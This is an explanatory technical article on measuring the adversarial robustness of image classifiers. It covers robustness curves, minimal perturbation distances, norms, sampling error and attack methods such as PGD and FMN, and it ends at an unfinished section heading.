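# Estimating robustness curves of classifiers from minimal adversarial perturbations

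## Classifiers, adversarial perturbations and distributions

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Much of the research on adversarial robustness uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images with ten labels, including airplane, cat and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity, so the classifier receives a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. Most of the classifiers studied are neural networks, which are functions with many parameters that a training procedure adjusts to fit a large set of labelled examples. A trained network computes a score for each label and predicts the label with the highest score. Researchers measure robustness after training, when the classifier is a fixed function.

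Researchers evaluate a classifier on a test set of labelled inputs that they kept out of training. Clean accuracy, a, is the share of these inputs that the classifier labels correctly when they are unaltered. On CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compares models built to resist attack against this figure.

### Adversarial perturbations

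A network that classifies clean images accurately can still misclassify an image after a change that people can hardly see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The best-known example is from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, labelled correctly. They then changed every number in the image by 0.007, up or down, whichever increased the network's error. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 is the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The changed photograph looks the same as the original, but GoogLeNet labels it a gibbon.

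A change like this is an adversarial perturbation. Let x be the input, y its correct label and δ the perturbation, a list of numbers as long as x that is added to it entry by entry. The perturbation is adversarial if the classifier's label for x + δ is not y. Small δ are of interest because, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains, a small change is assumed to leave the true label the same. A picture of a panda with invisible speckle added still shows a panda, but a large enough δ could turn it into a picture of a gibbon, and the label "gibbon" would then be correct.

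Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such tiny changes matter using a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Shifting each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by ε times n times the average size of a weight. With thousands of inputs, the score can move a lot even when the shift in each input is invisible. Random noise does much less damage because its positive and negative effects on the score mostly cancel. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that a linear classifier tolerates more random noise than adversarial perturbation by a factor that grows as the square root of the number of inputs. Measuring how fragile an image is therefore requires a deliberate search for perturbations, since adding random noise would miss the most damaging ones.

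The minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong label. Its size is zero if the label is already wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that for a classifier with 80% accuracy, an attacker who will accept any wrong label needs a change of 0 in 20% of cases. Whether one keeps these zeros matters a good deal.

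A classifier can be perfectly accurate without being robust, or the reverse. In a toy example from Fawzi and colleagues, each image is a 5-by-5 grid with either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brightened by a small amount, say 0.01, in vertical-line images and darkened by the same amount in horizontal-line images. A classifier that adds up the pixels labels every image correctly. But subtracting 0.01 from each pixel of a vertical-line image brings it to the point where the label flips, although the line is still vertical. Conversely, no perturbation can change the output of a classifier that gives every image the same label, but such a classifier is useless.

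### The size of a perturbation

Finding the smallest perturbation requires a measure of size. Four measures are in common use, and each reduces a list of changes to a single number. The following example applies them to an invented perturbation of three numbers, δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0).

| Norm | What it measures | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many entries change | 2 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.03 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.07 |
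| ℓ2 | straight-line length | √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 0.04 |

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 rows are the cases p = 1 and p = 2 of ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and ℓ∞ is the limit as p → ∞. ℓ0 is usually called a norm, but strictly it isn't one, because doubling every entry of δ doesn't change the number of nonzero entries. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count altered pixels under ℓ0, not altered colour values.

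A perturbation size ε, often called a budget, is the largest change that an evaluation allows, measured in a specified norm. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are multiples of 1/255 because 8-bit colour stores each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 rescales intensities to the range from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255, or about 0.004. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets an attacker change every intensity in the image independently by up to eight steps. A red value of 100, for example, can end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

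In *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of the same name, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set the budgets that most later work uses: 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. They took these thresholds from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that no permitted change should alter the true label. Each of the two CIFAR-10 budgets allows perturbations that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget, however, allows a single value to change by 0.5, or about 127 steps of 1/255, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

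None of these distance measures matches human perception, as Carlini and Wagner concede. In some settings the size of the perturbation does not matter. For example, an attacker disguising malware can change as much of the file as they like, as long as it still works. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited", but defend it because it is precise enough to measure and because a classifier that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

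### Robust accuracy at one fixed size

For a fixed norm and ε, the standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of all inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε. Inputs that it misclassifies without any perturbation count as failures. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and cannot increase as ε grows.

Robust accuracy is hard to compute because it depends on every allowed perturbation. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, and in practice no known method handles large networks. RobustBench therefore runs AutoAttack, a set of four attack algorithms, each of which works on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Finding an adversarial perturbation proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but one may still exist when all four attacks fail, so the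 percentage on the leaderboard is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 8/255 was a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The bottom entry, an ordinarily trained network included for comparison, had a higher clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0.0%, because shifting each colour value by at most eight steps was enough to produce a wrong label for practically every test image. Bunzel puts the averages for the 98 robust models on that leaderboard at 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy.

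The second-placed entry shows that the upper bound can be loose. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design lowered the figure to 73.10%. The maintainers of RobustBench ask for such outside attacks and rank models by the lowest figure anyone has obtained.

Robust accuracy at a single ε also discards most of the information about each image's robustness. The top network's 73.71% counts the images that it still classifies correctly at 8/255, but some of them may fail at 9/255 and others only at 30/255. The figure also doesn't distinguish images that failed at 1/255 from those that failed just below 8/255. Bosman, Berger and colleagues make this criticism in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* and add that evaluators have to choose ε in advance, perhaps without a good basis. Recording the size of the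 minimal adversarial perturbation for each input and examining the distribution of those sizes avoids both problems.

### Distributions of distances

A cumulative distribution function F gives, for any threshold t, the probability F(t) that a randomly drawn value is t or less. F never decreases as t rises, because raising the threshold can only include more values. If the values are the sizes of minimal adversarial perturbations, F(8/255) is the probability that a perturbation of size 8/255 or less is enough to produce a wrong label.

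F is unknown, but we can estimate it from a list of measured distances using the empirical distribution function, which gives the share of observed values at or below each threshold. Suppose five images have distances of 0, 3, 5, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255. The function starts at 1/5, because one image is already misclassified and so has distance zero. It jumps to 2/5 at 3, 3/5 at 5, 4/5 at 9 and 1 at 14, and is flat between jumps. At 8 it is 3/5, so the sample's robust accuracy at 8/255 is 2/5. The same subtraction gives the sample's robust accuracy at every ε, so the function is essentially a robustness curve.

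### Samples and populations

A test set, whatever its size, is a sample from the population people want to know about, which is all the inputs of that kind that the classifier might meet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, describe the step from sample to population as an assumption beneath nearly all empirical evaluation in machine learning. Researchers can compute test error but not population error, so they use the first as a proxy for the second. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes the same step for language-model tests, treating the questions as a draw from an infinite "super-population" of questions that nobody has written down.

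A different sample of inputs would have given a somewhat different result. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples of the same size. If each input scores 1 when it has some property and 0 when it does not, and p is the share of ones in the population, then a single score has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n, so its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which can be estimated by using the observed share for p. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed share.

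The highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard is 73.71%. With 10,000 test images, the standard error for this value is 0.44 percentage points and the interval is about ±0.9 points. The interval widens to ±2.7 points with 1,000 images and ±8.6 points with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many images. The same arithmetic applies to the height of an empirical distribution function at any one threshold, since that height is also a share.

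Small discrepancies of this sort turn up in published work. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which still lists the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, evaluates its models on a random quarter of the test images and reports scores about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. For 2,500 images and a share near 74% the standard error is 0.9 points, so a shift of that size is nothing remarkable. (The paper also leaves out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which can only push scores up.)

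The formula assumes independent draws. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, because results on questions about the same passage tend to be correlated. The formula also assumes that the sample comes from the population of interest, which is harder to ensure. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedure as faithfully as they could, with images from the same sources and the same instructions to labellers. One standard network's accuracy fell from 95.9% on the old CIFAR-10 images to 89.7% on 2,000 new ones, a gap too large to be explained by sampling error. They attributed it to the new images being slightly harder. Their study concerns clean accuracy, but there is no obvious reason to expect distances to generalise any better.

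Measuring a distance takes far more computation than checking a label, so samples of distances tend to be small. Bosman and colleagues took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for each of 12 networks kept only the images that the network classified correctly. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) used 1,000 images for each combination of model and norm. A few hundred or a few thousand measured distances support only limited conclusions about a classifier on all inputs of the same kind, because the sample is finite, may have been filtered, and often contains only bounds on the distances.

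## What a robustness curve measures

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed treating robustness as a function of the perturbation size instead of reporting it at one chosen size. For a classifier f, a norm and a population of labelled inputs (x, y), they define the height of the robustness curve at ε as

R(ε) = P(some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y),

where P is the probability over a random draw of (x, y). Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, use the same definition but allow any distance function in place of the norm.

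R is the cumulative distribution function of D, the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation. If some perturbation of size at most ε fools the classifier on an input, the smallest one can't be larger than ε, so D ≤ ε. Conversely, if D ≤ ε, the minimal perturbation itself has size at most ε and fools the classifier. The two conditions hold for the same inputs, so R(ε) = P(D ≤ ε). This argument assumes that a smallest fooling perturbation exists. If the region of wrong labels excludes its edge, it has no nearest point, and R(ε) and P(D ≤ ε) can disagree at ε = D. This can't happen with 8-bit images, because there are only finitely many of them.

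At ε = 0 the attacker can change nothing, so R(0) is the ordinary error rate, 1 − a. As ε grows, the curve rises or stays flat, but it need not reach 1. If ten labels are equally common, a classifier that gives every image the same label is right on a tenth of the images. No perturbation changes its output, so R stays at 0.9 for every ε.

### An example with ten inputs

Suppose the whole population is ten inputs whose minimal adversarial perturbations have sizes 0, 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2, 3.0 and 4.1 in arbitrary units. The classifier gets the two inputs with size 0 wrong without any perturbation, so clean accuracy is 0.8 and the curve starts at 0.2. Five of the ten sizes are at most 1, so R(1) = 0.5. The input at exactly 1.0 counts because a budget of 1 allows a perturbation of that size; just below ε = 1, the curve is at 0.4. The curve reaches 1 at ε = 4.1.

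The difference between the curve's heights at two distances is the share of inputs whose minimal adversarial distance lies between them. For example, R(2) − R(1) = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which corresponds to the inputs at 1.4 and 1.9. The area between the curve and a horizontal line at height 1 is the mean distance, here 1.49, because each input adds a strip one tenth high that runs from zero to its distance.

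Many authors instead plot robust accuracy, 1 − R(ε), which starts at a and falls as ε grows. Scionis and colleagues call this the robustness–perturbation curve. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a comparison of 15 attacks and 16 defended models, uses "robustness curves" for plots of either accuracy or attack success rate against the budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting both, and point out that this takes little computation with an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation, because one can sort the distances and sweep a threshold along them. The more robust classifier has the lower curve in a plot of R and the higher curve in a plot of 1 − R.

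### What counts as a failure

R compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the original input's true label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) classifies definitions of robustness by the comparison they make. It calls the definition behind R "corrupted instance" and the alternatives "prediction change" and "error region".

| Curve | A perturbation succeeds if f(x + δ) differs from | Height at ε = 0 | Treatment of a misclassified input |
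|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness curve, R(ε) | the true label of x | 1 − a | counts as a failure at every ε |
| Prediction-change curve | the original prediction, f(x) | 0 | counts once ε is large enough to change its label |
| Error-region curve | the true label of x + δ | 1 − a | counts as a failure at every ε |

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer define the prediction-change curve alongside R. They call it the margin curve because its height at ε is the share of inputs within ε of a decision boundary. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues defined an earlier version, the "adversarial frequency", in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016). It is the probability that the distance to the nearest change of label is at most ε.

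For a correctly classified input, f(x) equals y and the two definitions agree. They differ only on misclassified inputs. Suppose that in the ten-input example it takes perturbations of 0.6 and 2.5 to change the labels of the two inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The prediction-change curve then starts at 0, stands at 0.4 when R is 0.5 at ε = 1, and meets R at ε = 2.5. In general the gap between the curves is the share of inputs that are misclassified and whose label no perturbation of size ε can change. It starts at 1 − a and can only shrink. (The conditional curve R_c, which leaves the misclassified inputs out altogether, is at 3/8 when ε = 1.)

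The prediction-change curve measures the stability of the classifier's output, whether or not that output is right. A perturbation that corrects a wrong label therefore counts against the classifier, and a wrong label that no perturbation can change counts in its favour. For the classifier that always gives the same label, the prediction-change curve is zero everywhere, while R is 0.9. Göpfert and colleagues plot a less extreme example. The label is +1 or −1, the first feature equals the label except for occasional flips, and the classifier predicts the sign of that feature. If the flips affect 5% of inputs, R is 0.05 for all ε below 1 and the prediction-change curve is 0. At ε = 1 the attacker can bring the feature to zero, where the sign changes, and both curves jump to 1.

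Under the error-region definition, a perturbation succeeds if the classifier's prediction for the perturbed input differs from that input's own true label. This definition coincides with R whenever perturbations of size ε don't change the true label, since the label of x + δ is then still y. If the classifier is also correct on every original input, all three definitions agree. Diochnos and colleagues stress that these conditions can fail. If a classifier is correct on every possible input, its error-region curve is zero at every ε, but R can still be large if small perturbations change the true label.

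Their main example shows how much the distance can differ between definitions. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the true rule and the classifier both have the form "positive if all of these bits are 1". Suppose the true rule involves 5 bits, and the classifier requires those 5 and 95 others. The classifier is wrong only when the 5 bits are all 1 and some of the others are not, which happens about 3% of the time. In a typical string, about 50 of the classifier's 100 bits are 0, and an attacker must flip all of them before the classifier labels the string positive. The average distance under prediction change is therefore about 50 bits, and under the definition behind R it is only slightly less. An attacker can cause an error with far fewer flips by setting the 5 relevant bits to 1, which makes the string truly positive while the classifier still labels it negative. By Diochnos and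 colleagues' bound, the average error-region distance is at most 6 bits.

They conclude that the error region should be the default definition. It is hard to measure because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, perturbed inputs usually have no labels. Drawing an error-region curve for images would require people to label the perturbed images. R needs only the labels already in the test set, and for images it is a good substitute as long as ε is small enough that the perturbed image still shows the same thing.

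### Crossing curves

A single perturbation size is enough to rank two classifiers if one's curve lies below the other's at every size, but curves often cross, and then the ranking depends on the size chosen. Risse and colleagues give a toy example with two classifiers that both separate the data perfectly. One has a smooth boundary that passes within ε of half the points, and its error is 0.5 at both ε and 2ε. The other has a boundary that stays more than ε but less than 2ε from every point, so its error is 0 at ε and 1 at 2ε.

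They found the same thing in published CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives their estimates of R under ℓ∞ for networks with the same small architecture but different training.

| Training method | R(1/255) | R(4/255) | R(8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR + AT | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR-UNIV | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

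Adversarial training uses images that an attack has perturbed. KW, named after Wong and Kolter, minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The two MMR methods push decision boundaries away from the training points. One also uses adversarial training, and the other handles several norms at once. Of the four robust methods, adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255 and the highest at 8/255. Its error is 0.38 at the smallest perturbation size, compared with 0.43 for KW, but 0.68 at 4/255, compared with 0.57. With 10,000 test images, gaps of 5 and 11 points are too large to be sampling error. Because the figures come from attacks, each is a lower bound on the true R.

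The rows for adversarial training and KW explain the reversal when they are read as distributions. The adversarially trained network has fewer images that fail at perturbations up to 1/255 than the KW network, but many more that fail between 1/255 and 4/255, where R rises by 0.30 for adversarial training and by 0.14 for KW.

Risse and colleagues also proved that two robustness curves can cross in almost any pattern. For any two disjoint finite sets of thresholds, they construct a distribution and two perfectly accurate classifiers so that the first has the lower error at every threshold in one set and the higher error at every threshold in the other. All inputs lie on a line, with one class on the left, the other on the right and a wide gap between them. The first classifier's boundary is at the left edge of the gap, and the second's is at the right edge. Small perturbations can then fool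 the first classifier only on left-hand points and the second only on right-hand points, so one can place the steps of each curve independently.

For example, the first classifier can have the lower error at ε = 1 and 3 and the higher error at 2 and 4. This happens if a seventh of the probability lies 0.5 from the second classifier's boundary and two sevenths lie 2.5 from it, while two sevenths lie 1.5 from the first classifier's boundary and two sevenths lie 3.5 from it. At the four thresholds, the first classifier's errors are then 0, 2/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the second's are 1/7, 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. The main text of the paper states the result for any two disjoint sets of thresholds, but the proof covers finite sets, and some restriction is needed. A cumulative distribution function is continuous from the right, so a classifier with strictly lower error at one threshold also has lower error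 at slightly larger ones. The order therefore can't alternate between, for instance, the rational and the irrational thresholds.

Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them reported results at a single threshold. Besides making rankings arbitrary, using a single threshold invites a kind of overfitting. A training method can push decision boundaries just beyond that threshold and gain little robustness at others. For networks trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the slope of the curve changes at roughly 0.1, which an evaluation at 0.1 alone could not have revealed. Risse and colleagues read this change as a possible sign of such overfitting.

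Rankings of newer models also change with the perturbation size ε. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at each of ten perturbation sizes. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places as ε varied. Under ℓ∞, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Some of this movement is expected, because a ranking at ε close to zero is a ranking by clean accuracy. Ranks also exaggerate small differences, especially when they are based on only 1,000 images. The instability was also uneven. Under ℓ∞, the researchers saw just one pair of models that changed order only at perturbations larger than the standard benchmark budget.

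Some of the reversals are large, though. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network by Wang and colleagues has 71.1% robust accuracy, and one that Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together has 58.9%. At larger budgets the second network overtakes the first. It also scores slightly higher, 60.4 to 59.5, on the Defense Optimality Index, which Scionis and colleagues propose for ranking models without choosing an ε. The index divides the area under a model's robust-accuracy curve by the area for a hypothetical model that has the best distance in the pool on every image. The area under such a curve is the mean distance, so ranking by the index is the same as ranking by mean distance. This removes the arbitrary threshold, but it lets large distances on some images make up for small ones on others. The index also doesn't show whether a model's robustness lies at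 small or large perturbations, a limitation Scionis and colleagues acknowledge for the underlying area. Here, the network by Wang and colleagues is the better choice for someone worried about small perturbations, despite its lower index.

A robustness curve also depends on the norm used to measure perturbations, and two curves that cross under one norm may not cross under another. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the ℓ2 norm of w, and the ℓ∞ distance is |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Changing the norm therefore stretches or compresses the curve horizontally without altering its shape. The scaling factor depends on w, so it can differ between two classifiers, and Risse and colleagues give an example in which the curves cross under ℓ2 but never meet under ℓ∞. If the boundary is curved,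 the shape of the robustness curve can change too. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, so the ℓ2 curve jumps from 0 to 1 in one step, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves rise gradually.

### The useful range of ε

R counts a changed label as a failure even when the perturbation is large enough to change the image's true class and the classifier has made no mistake. For example, if pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, to which the classifier can give only one label. With ten equally common labels, R(0.5) is therefore at least 0.9 for any classifier.

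To find out where such limits begin, Risse and colleagues measured the distances between inputs of different classes in six datasets, five of them image datasets. Under ℓ∞ the smallest distance is 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. Any classifier has to trade accuracy against robustness once perturbations reach half this distance. If two images with different labels are 0.27 apart, the image halfway between them is 0.135 from each, and any label the classifier gives it will be wrong for one of the two. Risse and colleagues argue that the trade-off starts at about the full distance, and put it at 0.25 for CIFAR-10.

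Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that this conflict does not arise below half the distance. If inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class has perfect robust accuracy at r. A perturbation of size r moves an input at most r away from its own class and leaves it at least r from every other. Yang and colleagues found a minimum separation of 0.212 in the CIFAR-10 training set. This is lower than Risse and colleagues' figure, as expected from a comparison of more images, since extra images can only reduce a minimum. Half of 0.212 is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual budget of 8/255. For the traffic signs, half the smallest distance is only about 9/255.

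These limits are too generous, because datasets contain only a tiny fraction of possible images. The nearest picture of a 5 in MNIST may be far from a given 3, but there are closer pictures that people would also call a 5. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define the relevant quantity for each input as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its true class. They searched for such perturbations on 100 MNIST digits and asked people to label the results, counting a success when more than 70% agreed on a new digit. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.3, which Risse and colleagues considered a reasonable target for MNIST, an automated method succeeded on 21% of the digits and manual editing on 26%. At 0.4, which is still less than half of the 0.88 that separates the classes in the dataset, the success rates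 were 37% and 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network whose robust accuracy at perturbation size 0.4 is provably at least 87%, so its R(0.4) is at most 0.13. On the manually edited digits, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. R(0.4) was low because the network still gave the old label after the digit had become a different one, which the error-region definition would have counted as an error. When perturbations are large enough to change the true class, a lower R can therefore mean a worse classifier.

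Evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests that 8/255 is already close to this point for some images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images that AutoAttack had perturbed to fool their best network. From this small study they estimate that people give about 90% of AutoAttack's images their original label, and that the remaining 10% no longer fit it. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theorem, because their nearest-class rule would keep the original label on such images and score perfectly on R, even though people would disagree with it. But it undercuts the benchmark's assumption that no change within its budget alters the true label. It also suggests that a classifier with human judgement would have R(8/255) of about 0.10 rather than zero. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is at 0.26,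 so most of its failures at this size are still real errors.

Carlini and colleagues advise extending the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on every input. This is a sensible check on the attack, since one that fails at very large budgets is probably broken, but the right-hand part of the plot doesn't show which classifier is better. The curves for adversarial training and KW cross below 4/255, where few CIFAR-10 images are likely to have changed their true class. That crossing reflects a real difference between the two networks, whereas one at 60/255 would be of little interest.

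## Measuring the minimal perturbation of one input

To estimate a robustness curve from a sample, one needs the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation for each input. For an input x with correct label y, this means solving the problem

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y, with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The limits on the entries ensure that the perturbed input is still a valid image. Unless the classifier already mislabels x, we have to search for δ. It helps to use the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The margin is positive when the predicted label is right and negative when it is wrong, so the aim is to make it negative with as small a change as possible.

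### The exact distance for a linear classifier

Suppose there are two labels and the classifier chooses between them by the sign of the score w·x + b. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and Hölder's inequality limits that change:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. To flip the label, a perturbation has to cancel the score, so its ℓp norm must be at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q. Risse and colleagues proved that a perturbation of exactly this size is enough, so this is the minimal distance.

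For example, if w = (2, −1, 2), b = −1 and x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5), the score is 1.2 − 0.3 + 1.0 − 1 = 0.9.

| Norm for δ | Dual norm of w | Distance | A smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest weight: 2 | 0.9/2 = 0.45 | (−0.45, 0, 0) |
| ℓ2 | length: 3 | 0.9/3 = 0.30 | (−0.2, 0.1, −0.2) |
| ℓ∞ | sum of weights, ignoring sign: 5 | 0.9/5 = 0.18 | (−0.18, 0.18, −0.18) |

Each of these perturbations brings the score to exactly zero. The smallest ℓ1 perturbation can put the whole change into one entry with the largest absolute weight. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change, so every entry can move by that amount without increasing the norm. The formula ignores the limits on pixel values, so the true distance can be larger if the perturbation would push an entry below 0 or above 1. With more than two labels, one applies the formula to the score gap between the correct label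 and each other label and takes the smallest result.

The formula works because a linear classifier has the same weights everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient (the rates at which the margin changes with each entry of the input) takes the place of the weights, and it varies from point to point. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear within each of a huge number of regions, but the weights differ between regions, and the nearest input that gets a wrong label may lie in any of them. Bosman and colleagues note that, for these networks, even deciding whether a fooling perturbation exists within a given ε is NP-complete.

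Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proved that even for a curved classifier, the distance is at least the score gap divided by the largest dual norm of the gap's gradient near the input. In the ℓ∞ row of the table, the gap is 0.9 and the dual norm is 5 everywhere, so the distance is guaranteed to be at least 0.18. If the classifier were curved and the dual norm rose to 9 at some point nearby, the guaranteed distance would drop to 0.1.

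Finding the steepest point is also hard. A closed-form bound exists for networks with one hidden layer, but Weng and colleagues say such a bound is hard to derive for deeper networks, and multiplying the bounds for each layer often gives a very loose result. Their method, CLEVER, samples gradients around x and uses extreme value theory to extrapolate to the maximum. This gives an estimate of a lower bound with no guarantee, since the sample may miss the steepest places.

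### Searching with attacks

Most researchers search for the minimal perturbation with gradient-based attacks. A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging perturbation of size at most ε. The best-known example, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and, if the perturbation is then larger than ε, pulls it back to size ε.

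One run of PGD shows only whether the attack succeeds at a given ε, so estimating the size of the minimal perturbation takes several runs. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, starts at ε = 1/255 for ℓ∞ perturbations. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until both outcomes have occurred. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the largest ε that failed and the smallest that succeeded, for ten runs in total.

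Suppose the true distance is 5.3/255 and the attack succeeds whenever success is possible. The ten runs then test 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125, in units of 1/255, and the search returns 5.3125. (Attacks usually treat pixel values as continuous, so distances can fall between whole steps.) But real attacks sometimes fail when they could have succeeded. Such a failure at 6 would restrict the search to the range from 6 to 8, which doesn't contain the true distance. Each run is also limited in how many queries it can make. A query is one forward pass through the network to compute the scores or one backward pass to compute the gradient. Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 queries per image, which leaves only about 200 for each of the ten runs.

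A minimum-norm attack avoids the repeated runs by changing its radius as it goes. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, introduced an attack of this kind called FMN. It starts from δ = 0 and repeats the following steps, usually a few hundred times:

1. Compute the margin and its gradient at the current perturbed image.
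2. Update the radius.
   - If no perturbation has fooled the classifier yet, set the radius to the current size of δ plus the margin divided by the gradient's dual norm.
   - If the current perturbation fools the classifier, record it if it is the smallest so far, and shrink the radius by a fraction γ.
   - If the current perturbation fails but an earlier one succeeded, widen the radius by the fraction γ.
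3. Move δ in the direction that lowers the margin, pull it back inside the radius, and clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Reduce γ and the step length slightly.

FMN first sets the radius with the linear formula, treating the network as linear around the current point. With the ℓ∞ numbers from the example, the first radius is 0.9/5 = 0.18. Suppose the network curves, so that at this distance the margin is still 0.1 and the dual norm has fallen to 2. The radius then grows to 0.18 + 0.1/2 = 0.23. If the next perturbation succeeds and γ is 5%, the radius shrinks to about 0.219, and if the one after that fails, it grows again to about 0.229. These swings get smaller as γ falls, while the perturbed image moves along the decision boundary towards a point that is closer to the original image than any other boundary point nearby. At the end, FMN returns the smallest perturbation it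 has recorded. Another part of the boundary may be closer to the original image, but the algorithm cannot detect this.

FMN returns a distance for each input, so one run gives the success rate at every ε. This need not make the attack weaker. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet18 network, using a fixed ℓ1 budget of 1 and giving each attack 1,000 queries. FMN fooled the network on 38.4% of the images and PGD on 31.4%.

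Scionis and colleagues turned another fixed-budget attack, Auto-PGD (APGD), into a minimum-norm attack in the same way, and called it APGD_min. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and AutoAttack uses it. APGD_min gives each image its own radius. It sets the first radius with the linear estimate, then shrinks it towards the norm of the best perturbation after a success and widens it after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, and at checkpoints the attack halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example so far.

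### Why attack distances are upper bounds

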